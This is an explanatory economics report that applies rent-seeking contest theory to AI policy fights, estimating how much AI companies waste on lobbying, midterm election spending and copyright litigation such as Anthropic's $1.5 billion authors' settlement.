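With open entry, rivals keep joining until it no longer pays, as Krueger's licence-seekers did. Suppose the prize is $100 million, *d* is 1, and each rival pays a fixed cost of $1 million to join. Each rival's expected gain before that cost is *R*/*n*², which falls to $1 million when there are ten rivals, so entry stops there. The ten spend $90 million on the contest and $10 million on joining it, which uses up the whole prize. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, describe this as spending $1 to capture $1, the result Posner started from. But entry is often limited. Only rights holders can sue over a copyright, and few companies have the political connections to compete for a favourable law.

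Risk aversion usually lowers spending, because competitors are certain to pay but may not win. Hillman and Samet proved this for all-pay auctions with any number of equal rivals. In a raffle-like contest the effect is less clear, because spending more also lowers a company's chance of ending up with nothing. A large company with dozens of lawsuits can expect its wins and losses to average out, but a start-up that a single judgment could bankrupt may spend more on its defence than the formula suggests.

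A limited budget on one side often lowers spending on both sides. In the $20 million dispute with *d* at 1, each side would like to spend $5 million. If the publishers can afford only $2 million, the seller's best response is to spend about $4.3 million, and the total falls from $10 million to $6.3 million. If the limit applies to a side with a much larger stake, however, the weaker side may spend more because it has a better chance of winning. With stakes of 10 and 1, limiting the stronger side to 0.4 raises the weaker side's spending from 0.08 to 0.23, although the total still falls. Outside funding can remove such limits. For example, lawyers who work for a share of any award let authors fight cases they could not otherwise afford.

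Free-riding inside an industry can lower spending much further. Suppose ten labs would each gain $1 billion from a law that would cost a single opponent $10 billion. If the labs acted together, each side would have $10 billion at stake, and the two sides would spend $5 billion in total. But if each lab decides separately how much to contribute, it ignores what its lobbying is worth to the other nine. The labs then spend as if their combined stake were $1 billion, and total spending by both sides falls to $0.91 billion. A trade association that can make its members pay would push the total back toward $5 billion.

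A larger group can sometimes make more effort in total than a smaller one. Corchón discusses groups in which each extra unit of effort costs a member more than the last, as when executives have less and less time to spare. A larger group can then spread the work more widely, so its total effort is higher even though each member does less. The result also depends on whether members have to divide the prize. If a member's cost rises with effort to the power *β*, and the value of winning to each member falls with group size to the power *α*, the smaller group makes more effort in total only if *α* + 1 is greater than *β*. A legal precedent is worth as much to each publisher however many others can use it, so *α* is 0 and being larger does not reduce the group's total effort. A fixed settlement fund has to be shared, so *α* is 1 and the smaller group makes more effort in total as long as *β*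 is below 2.

### What people spend in laboratory contests

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the prize, the number of rivals and *d*, and then record what people spend. In a 1989 experiment by Millner and Pratt, pairs of participants competed for $8. The model predicts that each should spend $2 when *d* is 1, using up 50 percent of the prize between them. They spent $2.24 on average, which used up 56 percent. When *d* was 3, they used up 84 percent. Millner and Pratt found a large gap between this result and the formula's impossible prediction of 150 percent. Baye and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they compared it with the correct prediction of at least 97.5 percent.

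Later experiments mostly found far more overspending. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of equal rivals with *d* at 1. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the model predicts, by 10 to 256 percent, with a median of 72 percent. With two rivals, the median excess would use up 86 percent of the prize.

Overspending gets worse as the number of rivals grows. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, people overspent by 30 percent in groups of two, 61 percent in groups of four and 230 percent in groups of nine. Pairs therefore used up about 65 percent of the prize, groups of four about 120 percent, and groups of nine almost three times its value.

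Part of the reason seems to be that people make mistakes. In another experiment, four people competed for a prize of 120, and the model predicted that each would spend 22.5. Those who had 60 to spend spent 29.3 on average, and those who had 40 spent 21.0. People choosing at random would have spent 30 and 20 on average, so the results look much more like confusion than careful calculation, though Sheremeta warns that having more money may also make people more willing to spend it. Some people also enjoy winning for its own sake. When the prize was zero, more than 40 percent of participants still paid to compete for it, and those who paid more also tended to spend more when the prize was real.

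*Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2023) reanalysed the same 30 studies. Overspending was higher in contests that people played only once, which suggests that they learn from experience. It rose with the amount people had available to spend, but only up to a point. The studies came from only five Western countries, and the analysis could not give larger studies more weight.

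Adding 72 percent to every estimate for AI companies would be a mistake. The participants were spending small sums that experimenters had usually just given them, while a company can hire people who have fought similar cases before. Real political spending also tends to be far below what the simple model predicts. The model is better at predicting which contests will draw more effort. In a later survey, Sheremeta (2018), *Experimental Research on Contests*, most of the predictions about whether effort would rise or fall held up, including the effects of larger prizes and of mismatched rivals. The model is therefore safer for comparing disputes than for estimating the exact cost of one.

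### Choosing the numbers for a real dispute

1. Work out each side's stake as the difference in present value between winning and losing. Include the effect on later cases. The sum that changes hands in a settlement can be much smaller than this.
2. Count the parties that set their own budgets and have enough at stake to take part. Companies that pool their money count as one. If they support the same outcome but contribute separately, begin with the largest single stake among them instead of the industry's total.
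3. Ask who would probably win if both sides spent the same amount. This gives *q*.
4. To choose *d*, imagine an evenly balanced dispute in which one side doubles its spending and the other does not respond. The odds become 2^*d* to 1. If the first side's chance would rise from 50 to 59 percent, *d* is about 0.5. A rise to 67 percent means that *d* is 1, and a rise to 80 percent means that it is 2. If the chance would rise only to 52 percent, *d* is about 0.12, and two equal rivals would use up just 6 percent of the prize.
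5. Check that *d* is no higher than *n*/(*n* − 1). If it is far above that, use the all-pay results.
6. Adjust for open entry, tight budgets and the risk of bankruptcy. Then repeat the calculation with at least one higher and one lower value of *d*, because nobody is likely to know it precisely.
7. Subtract any part of the spending that was useful or was itself a transfer.

If actual spending figures later come out, they can be used to check the choice of model. Tullock's formula implies that two sides paying the same price for effort should spend in proportion to their stakes, whatever the values of *d* and *q*. If a company with a tenth of its opponent's stake spends just as much, it probably has more to lose than it appears to, or the opponent has reached a budget limit. If both sides spend far less than predicted, money may have little influence on the outcome, or free-riding may be reducing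 their spending. Very different budgets in a series of similar contests between equal rivals suggest an all-pay auction.

Which model fits also depends on how disputes end. Hillman and Samet intended their model for prizes that one side wins outright, so it fits badly if politicians usually give each side part of what it wants. Tullock's formula can describe shares of a prize as well as chances of winning it, but effort in the formula always rises with the rent, and *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (Dickson, 2018) shows that effort may fall as a shared rent grows. If several parties can win at once, Leppala finds that total effort may rise even as the dissipation ratio falls, so the waste can be large even when the ratio is low. If a bill dies in committee, nobody may get the prize. Jia and colleagues describe versions of the model that allow for this by adding a constant to the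 denominator.

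## Counting lobbying and election spending

American law requires companies and campaign groups to disclose much of their political spending, so outsiders can measure this part of the competition for AI rents better than any other. They can also use the records to test contest theory, which predicts far more spending than the records contain.

### Reading the federal lobbying reports

Companies that lobby the federal government report their spending every quarter. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, who run the system, exempt organisations that spend $16,000 or less a quarter on in-house lobbying. According to GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, a report by Congress's audit office, people count as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for that client over three months. A chief executive who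 visits a few senators a year would not normally count as a lobbyist.

Lobbying spending is easy to count twice. A company must include payments to outside lobbying firms in its own report, and those firms report the same money as income. Companies must also report the part of their trade association dues that pays for lobbying, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Updates LDA Guidance* (2010), so adding an association's total to its members' totals counts some money twice. The safest method is to use each company's own report and leave out those of its outside firms and associations.

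| Federal lobbying, $ million | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Google | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 or 5.3 | – |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | – | 2.7 or 3.0 | – |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | – |
| OpenAI | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | – |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | – | 1.3 | – |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together | 3.8 | – | 4.4 | 7.5, or about 5.4 |

The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from AllMind's *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*. For the second quarter, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $5.3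 million for its parent company, Alphabet. The totals probably differ because parts of the company file separately, so quarters can be compared only if their totals cover the same parts.

Meta's third-quarter figure is from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the same quarter at about $7.5 million, 22 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own figures add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added outside lobbying firms' reports to the companies' own. If so, 22 percent growth from $4.4 million gives about $5.4 million for the third quarter.

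Either way, the labs' spending is growing fast from a low base. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026. Meta still spends three times as much, but its total has barely changed in a year.

### How much of a large company's lobbying is about AI

Almost all of Anthropic's lobbying concerns AI in some way, but Meta also lobbies on many other subjects, and its reports don't break down spending by subject. According to Axios, its main subjects in the second quarter of 2026 were online child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure. If Meta divided the $6 million equally among these four, it spent about $1.5 million on AI transparency, or $3 million counting energy, which it needs for data centres. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because Meta also lobbied on other subjects.

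Another method counts only the growth in a company's lobbying spending since AI became a major political issue. Meta's rose by $0.1 million between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. This method can badly underestimate AI lobbying, because a company can move its lobbyists from privacy bills to AI bills without spending more.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* instead adds up lobbying firms' income from filings that mention AI or related terms, and finds almost $130 million for 2025, including $37.2 million in the last quarter. This counts the whole fee even when AI was only one of several subjects, and the search terms include smart glasses and self-driving cars. Lobbyists also have a reason to mention AI when they can. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobbying group, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington,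 Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that if you have worked on technology policy, you have "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist".

But the Bloomberg figures include groups that a list of technology companies would miss. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers spent more on registered lobbyists than Anthropic did.

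At their rate in the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spend about $20 million a year on lobbying. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives $21.25 million a quarter for seven large technology companies, or $20 million without Nvidia. If 25–50% of that was for AI, it adds $20–40 million a year, for a total of $40–60 million. Adding all the lobbying firms' AI-related income, at its late 2025 rate, would bring the total to about $210 million but would count some money twice. A middle figure of $100 million a year is reasonable, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

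Federal reports also generally leave out grants to think tanks and advertisements that urge the public to contact Congress. Nonprofits' tax returns can reveal some of the grants, but usually long after they were made. Companies can also buy political advice without disclosing it. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for help with its messaging, but the fees don't appear in the records because the firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, according to Bloomberg Government. Each state has its own rules for lobbying its government, so a fuller count would mean searching each state's register for companies and their subsidiaries.

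### What AI donors gave and spent in the midterms

Most of the election money went through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs have to name their donors, but nonprofits that spend on politics often don't have to, so some of the money can't be traced.

Two networks of these groups fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections to Congress. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. The rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and got much of its support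 from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million.

Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two donations. Earle calls the group a super PAC, but Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes it as a nonprofit and says Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go toward elections. Public First Action still gave $3 million to a group backing a candidate in New York. This need not have broken the condition, because a group with several donors can use the restricted money for other work and spend the rest on elections. The condition may therefore have made little difference to how much money Public First Action had for elections.

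AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on such money. But Stan reports that AI super PACs spent only $79 million, across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, and Anthropic's restricted gifts could account for up to $40 million more of the difference. The rest presumably paid for staff, advertising about issues rather than candidates, and state races.

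Waste depends more on the amount spent than on the amount given. A donation is a transfer until the group uses it to hire people or buy advertisements. Even then, part of the payment may be a rent for a television station that can charge more in an election season. The resource cost was therefore probably between $79 million and $160 million, the total given minus Leading the Future's remaining cash. That is $40–80 million a year over the two years between congressional elections.

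Some totals combine AI money with cryptocurrency money, which was spent to influence different laws. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million for the two industries, of which $170 million came from crypto. The remaining $80 million closely matches Stan's figure. Including the crypto money would more than triple the AI total. It would also make Ohio's Senate race, where the crypto industry spent $64 million, the largest "AI" fight, although that race had little to do with AI.

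Federal totals also miss some spending on state politics. Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars to its own super PACs, including one called Meta California, according to Issue One. A complete count would add spending on state races from state election records, excluding any already in federal filings.

The AI groups' spending achieved little. In South Carolina's Senate race, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

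A super PAC's overall win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because it can back candidates who were going to win anyway. White found that Fairshake, the main crypto network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI groups had also become cautious by the autumn. Just before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

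### The fight over New York's 12th District

The most expensive AI fight was the Democratic primary for one seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had helped write the RAISE Act, a New York law on AI safety. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, together somewhat more than the $21.3 million that Sledge gives for both networks. Even the lower total is about 42 percent of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

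Since rivals in Tullock's model spend in proportion to their stakes, Stan's figures would mean that Public First had nearly twice as much at stake as Leading the Future. If decisiveness, *d*, is 1 and the sides are otherwise evenly matched, the first-order conditions give stakes of about $66 million for Public First and $36 million for Leading the Future. If *d* is 0.1, the stakes are roughly $600 million and $320 million.

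One of 435 House votes is unlikely to be worth that much to either side. A better explanation is that both were trying to influence other politicians. Leading the Future had a reason to show that anyone who wrote an AI safety law would face an expensive campaign, and Public First had a reason to show that they would get help. That makes the stake much larger than the seat, but also very hard to estimate.

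Halving both budgets would have saved about $11.5 million and, in the model, left each side's chances unchanged. Voters would have lost some information about the candidates' records on AI, which is the main reason not to treat the whole sum as waste. Leading the Future defeated Bores but may not have gained much on policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

### Why the spending is so small

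All these sums are tiny compared with what companies could gain or lose from government decisions. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia raised its annual lobbying budget to $4.9 million while restrictions on exports to China were costing it an estimated $50 billion in sales. At Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75 percent, those sales would have produced up to $37.5 billion in gross profit. If Nvidia faced one opponent with an equal stake and *d* were 1, each would spend more than $9 billion.

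In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argued that most political donations are a form of consumption. People give because they enjoy taking part or believe in a cause, and their money has little effect on how legislators vote. This could explain some of the AI donations, especially by people who sincerely think AI is dangerous or that regulation would be disastrous. It fits the large donations less well, because most of the money came from a few companies and investors with a direct financial interest, and Leading the Future's plan to override state laws would benefit many of the businesses its donors own. Consumption also doesn't explain why Nvidia, which answers to its shareholders, employs lobbyists, or why it doesn't employ many more.

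Free-riding better explains low spending on laws that affect the whole industry, such as a single national rulebook. It would help explain why so much of Leading the Future's money came from a few donors. Andreessen and Horowitz run a firm that invests in many AI companies, so they would capture more of the benefit than the owners of one small developer. But free-riding can't explain Nvidia's tiny lobbying budget, because Nvidia dominates the market for advanced AI chips and would itself have kept most of the profit from selling them to China.

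Money may be bad at changing outcomes. The elections support this, since the side that spent more lost in New York and the largest spending effort in a competitive general election race also failed. But a few races can't prove it, because groups often spend most where their candidate is in trouble. Election results also don't show whether lobbying works. If Nvidia's opponents had matched its $4.9 million, the formula would put *d* at about 0.0005, so doubling Nvidia's spending would raise its chances from 50 to only 50.01 percent. That effect seems too small. More likely, the first few million dollars help by getting a company's case heard, but the next few million add little because officials have limited time to listen. The standard formula doesn't allow for such a sharp drop in the effect of additional spending.

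A company or campaign group may also get its way by threatening to spend. Chamon and Kaplan (2013) argued in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* that interest groups can influence politicians by threatening to fund their opponents, so actual donations are only a small part of the pressure. Leading the Future's $100 million could have worked like this. Sledge describes the approach as building up a large fund and using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry. But the threat only works if politicians believe the spending will lose them votes. White argues that crypto groups' power in Congress rests heavily on fear of their dominance, and that their losses have now weakened it. The same is probably true of AI. If a threat succeeds, the money behind it stays unspent and uses almost no resources, even if the resulting law does a lot of harm.

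Finally, companies may be buying influence in ways that don't appear in the records. Technology executives have donated millions to President Trump's reconstruction of the White House's East Wing, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Bloomberg Government. Issue One reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Such access could be worth far more than an ordinary lobbyist's visit. But hidden spending alone is unlikely to explain why companies spend so little compared with what they stand to gain. Even if Nvidia spent ten times its disclosed budget, that would be only about 0.1 percent of what it stood to gain.

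For Nvidia, the most plausible explanation is a mix of quickly diminishing returns and cheap access to officials. Free-riding probably matters more for laws that affect every developer. In either case, it would be a mistake to estimate political waste by multiplying a law's value by the textbook dissipation ratio. It is better to start with recorded spending and add an allowance for what it misses.

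### Spending that does some good

Some of this money helps lawmakers make better decisions. They have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, according to POGO, and understanding many of them takes technical knowledge that companies have and congressional staff may not. When companies each provide different evidence, halving their lobbying would leave Congress worse informed.

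Some of the spending supports regulation. Public First outspent Leading the Future in New York, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic's lobbying also covers AI safety standards. Some lawmakers suspect the company wants rules that would hold back its competitors, though a rule can benefit both Anthropic and the public.

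Supporters of stricter rules can reasonably say that they spend money to defend the public against a well-funded opponent, much as potential victims of theft buy locks in Tullock's comparison. That may be a good reason for one side to keep spending, but the combined spending is still wasteful if both sides could cut their budgets without changing the result.

Nobody has measured what share of AI lobbying and campaign spending is useful. If lobbying spending is $100 million a year and election spending is $60 million, and between half and nine tenths of the total is wasted, the waste is $80–144 million a year. That is less than 0.1 percent of the $183 billion that American users gain from AI. Using the top of both spending ranges and counting every dollar as waste would raise the share to only about 0.16 percent.

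## Counting the cost of lawsuits and content licences

Lawsuits over AI move far more money than lobbying does, so it is easy to overestimate how much they waste. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers for downloading their books from pirate websites. That is more than nine times the estimate above for a year of AI lobbying and election spending, but most of it is a transfer from one party to another. The real cost is the time that lawyers, experts and staff spend on the case, including the work of finding everyone with a claim.

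### Where Anthropic's $1.5 billion went

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge ruled in the summer of 2025 that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate sites. The parties settled before a jury could set damages for the piracy. A second judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. By then authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 books on the settlement's list, or 91.3 percent.

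The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) contains unusually detailed figures for the cost of the case. The split between transfer and resource cost in this table is inferred from those figures.

| Part of the $1.5 billion | $ million | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and publishers | 1,377.5 | Transfer |
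| Lawyers' time at hourly rates | 27.1 | Resource cost |
| Lawyers' fees above hourly rates | 74.5 | Mostly transfer |
| Experts, documents, mediation and other expenses | 2.6 | Resource cost |
| Contacting owners and paying claims (reserve) | 18.2 | Resource cost |
| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | 0.05 | Payment for their time |

The authors' lawyers first asked for 20 percent of the fund, then for 12.5 percent. The court awarded them 6.8 percent, or $101.6 million. It valued 34,382 hours of work, about a third of them still to be done, at $27.1 million, an average of $788 an hour. It then multiplied the total by 3.75, partly because the lawyers had risked getting nothing.

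Only the $27.1 million measures the work done on this case. The 3.75 multiplier adds another $74.5 million, which would just cover the lawyers' hours on lost cases if they won 27 percent of cases like this one. An estimate that covers every lawsuit already counts those hours, so including the $74.5 million would count them twice. Even the $27.1 million may slightly overstate the cost of the work, because some of these lawyers charge $2,250 an hour, and part of that is probably a rent for scarce skills.

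A large fee can still cause waste by attracting people who want a share of it, as import licences did in Krueger's model. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms have appealed because the court gave them none of the money. Lawyers will therefore spend more time arguing over how to divide the fee.

After these deductions, Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports a payment of $3,127 for each claimed book. Authors and publishers usually split this equally if their contract is still in force. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million. The split affects only who gets the money, though many authors resent it. The resource cost comes from disputes over the split, which a court-appointed expert has to settle.

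Delay is also mostly a transfer. The two sides agreed terms in August 2025, but the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website gave the week of November 23, 2026, as the expected date of the first payments, which cover about 70 percent of each award. At 5 percent interest, a 15-month wait for $1.38 billion costs the recipients about $86 million, most of which goes to whoever holds the money in the meantime. According to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), Anthropic's share sale brought forward the final $450 million, which it could otherwise have paid in 2027.

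### Adding the other side's costs

The plaintiffs' side of the case used up about $48 million. Anthropic's costs can be estimated from those of the plaintiffs' lawyers, who by December 2025 had worked 22,491 hours, worth about $17.7 million at their average rate, and had $2.6 million in expenses. If Anthropic spent one to two times that total of about $20.3 million, its side cost $20–40 million. The whole dispute then used up $68–88 million, or 4.5–6 percent of the settlement.

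That figure excludes claimants' time. An hour of work for each claimed book, at $40 an hour, would add almost $18 million. The true amount is probably lower, because a publisher with thousands of titles can prepare its claims together.

Contest theory would have predicted much more waste. With $1.5 billion at stake, two equal rivals and *d* at 1, the two sides would together spend $750 million. Leaving out the cost of distributing the money, they spent about $50–70 million, which would put *d* at 0.07–0.09. One reason for the gap is that the basic model doesn't allow for a settlement. It assumes that both sides pay for the whole fight, but the lawyers stopped preparing for trial once they had a deal.

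The amount at stake was also very uncertain. American copyright law allows fixed damages without proof of loss, normally from $750 to $150,000 for each work. For the books on the list, damages could have ranged from $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic paid about four times the minimum, or 2 percent of the maximum. It must have feared a jury award well above the minimum, since otherwise losing at trial would have cost less than settling.

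Most owners accepted this compromise, but some wanted to try for more. The court counted 350 valid requests to leave the settlement, covering 1,802 books, and Writer Beware reports that 100 authors and publishers who left have since sued together. If we ignore legal costs, giving up $3,127 for a chance at $150,000 makes sense for anyone who thinks that chance is above 2 percent.

Anthropic got little from the settlement beyond an end to the case. It has to destroy the pirated files, and Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that the company told the court it had not used either pirated collection to train any model it had released commercially. Copyright owners also kept the right to sue over what its models produce and over anything it did after August 25, 2025. The payment may still do some good by persuading other developers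 to buy books rather than pirate them.

Anthropic could also easily afford the settlement. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* calls the deal a partial victory for the company because it cost less than 1 percent of the company's value at the time. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was taking in $16.8 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the settlement equals about eight days' revenue.

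### The OpenAI and Microsoft cases

The Bartz ruling did not settle whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that courts had not yet "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law applies to training (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). The most important pending decision is in New York, where one judge is jointly handling the lawsuits that authors and news publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft.

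The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission, especially when the result serves a new purpose and doesn't replace the original. Both sides have asked the judge to decide the question without a trial, but the judge had not ruled by the start of November 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. Damages would be $8.1 billion at $750 per work, or zero if OpenAI wins on fair use.

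The New York Times Company is one of the few parties that report what an AI lawsuit costs them. It spent $2.4 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to TheWrap's *The New York Times Tops 12 Million Subscribers for First Time*. It spent $4.2 million in the first quarter of 2026 (The New York Times Company, 2026) and $3.8 million in the third (久遠, 2026, *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*). At the 2026 rate, the lawsuit costs about $16 million a year, or roughly 3 percent of the company's operating profit. This figure probably leaves out most of the time that journalists and managers spend on the case.

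Outsiders are spending money on the case as well. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) reports that, over three days in late October, dozens of groups and individuals asked to file arguments. Midjourney, an image generator that artists and film studios are suing, supported OpenAI because a ruling for OpenAI could help its defence. A group of AI start-ups took the authors' side, perhaps because some had already paid for their data and didn't want rivals to get it free.

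If 50 of these filings cost $50,000 each, they cost $2.5 million in total. Much of the work probably overlapped. OpenAI published extracts from 20 briefs that supported it, and Rijo finds that together they make four arguments. If four briefs could have made those arguments equally well, the other 16 added nothing to the arguments, though a judge may also learn something from seeing who supports each side, particularly when a supporter is the US government.

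The main case is harder to call wasteful, because a clear ruling would help resolve dozens of others. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It argued that training ChatGPT was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, a distinction that could be especially useful.

### Music, images and former partners

Anthropic faces several lawsuits from music publishers. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* reports that Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs, seeking over $3 billion. That figure is the number of songs multiplied by $150,000, the maximum statutory damages per song. At the $750 minimum, the claim would be worth about $15 million, so the sum in a complaint is a poor estimate of the rent at stake.

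Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell followed with a suit against Anthropic on August 28, 2026. They also sued two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, personally, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic’s Claude Is Facing the Music Publishers Now* (2026). Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft* reports that the complaint covers scraping websites and destroying printed music to scan it. Suing founders individually takes more of their time and may make them more willing to settle.

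AI companies and their founders also sue each other. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused it of betraying its charitable purpose. In 2026 a judge dismissed all of his claims because he had brought them too late (Techyes, *Anthropic has officially filed to go public*, 2026). A decision on timing gives other companies little guidance about what founders may do with a charity they started, so most of what the two sides spent was probably wasted.

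Musk's company xAI separately sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's engineers to get trade secrets. A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI submit another. Some protection for secrets is useful, because companies would invest less in research if rivals could freely take the results. But a company can also use such a suit to discourage its staff from leaving. If the suit keeps an engineer in a job where they are less productive, the lost output could be worth more than the legal fees.

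### Estimating the total legal bill

Few companies disclose their legal costs, so a total has to start from the ones that do. The plaintiffs' side in Bartz spent about $20 million over the roughly 15 months to December 2025, or about $16 million a year, which is close to the New York Times's annual spending. The match may be a coincidence, but $16 million a year is a reasonable starting point for one side of a major case.

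Five disputes are on roughly that scale: the authors' and the news publishers' cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, the music publishers' cases against Anthropic, the cases against Midjourney, and Musk's fights with OpenAI. Counting both sides, they would cost $160 million a year. The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes Bartz as one of dozens of cases by copyright owners. If there are 50 smaller cases, and each costs $1 million a year per side, they add $100 million a year.

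| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major disputes, at $16 million a side | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Smaller cases | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Cost per side of a smaller case | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Total per year | $126 million | $260 million | $640 million |

The middle estimate is 0.14 percent of the $183 billion that American users gain from AI each year, and the high estimate is 0.35 percent. The number of major disputes affects the estimate most, and it could change quickly. One ruling against fair use could bring many new claims, and one in favor could end most existing ones.

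Some of this money pays for clearer law, probably mostly through the leading fair-use case. If a quarter to a half of the total is useful, the waste is $130–195 million a year. The useful share is a judgment, since nobody has measured what a clear ruling would be worth.

### Licences as settlements in advance

An AI company that fears a copyright lawsuit can buy a licence. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement for AI Downloads* (2025) notes that OpenAI and others had signed licences worth millions of dollars with large publishers, partly to avoid being sued. The price of a licence depends on what each side expects to happen in court.

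Suppose a publisher has a 30 percent chance of winning $1 billion from a lab, and a trial would cost each side $20 million. The publisher would win $300 million on average, or $280 million after its costs, so it should accept any settlement above $280 million. The lab would lose $320 million on average, including its own costs, so it should agree to pay anything below that. Any settlement between $280 million and $320 million is better for both than a trial, and saves the $40 million they would have spent on it.

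In general, if the chance of winning is *p*, the award is *J*, and the costs of the claimant and the defendant are *c* and *k*, both sides prefer any settlement *s* for which

*pJ* − *c* < *s* < *pJ* + *k*

The range is *c* + *k* wide, which is the amount they save. Where the price falls within the range depends on who bargains better and doesn't affect the waste.

This assumes they agree about the odds. If the publisher thinks it has a 40 percent chance of winning and the lab thinks it has 25 percent, the publisher will want at least $380 million and the lab will pay no more than $270 million, so they go to trial and spend the $40 million. No deal is possible if the gap between their estimates, multiplied by *J*, is larger than their combined costs. A gap of more than four percentage points is enough to prevent a deal when $1 billion is at stake, but with $100 million at stake and the same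 costs, they could disagree by up to 40 points and still settle.

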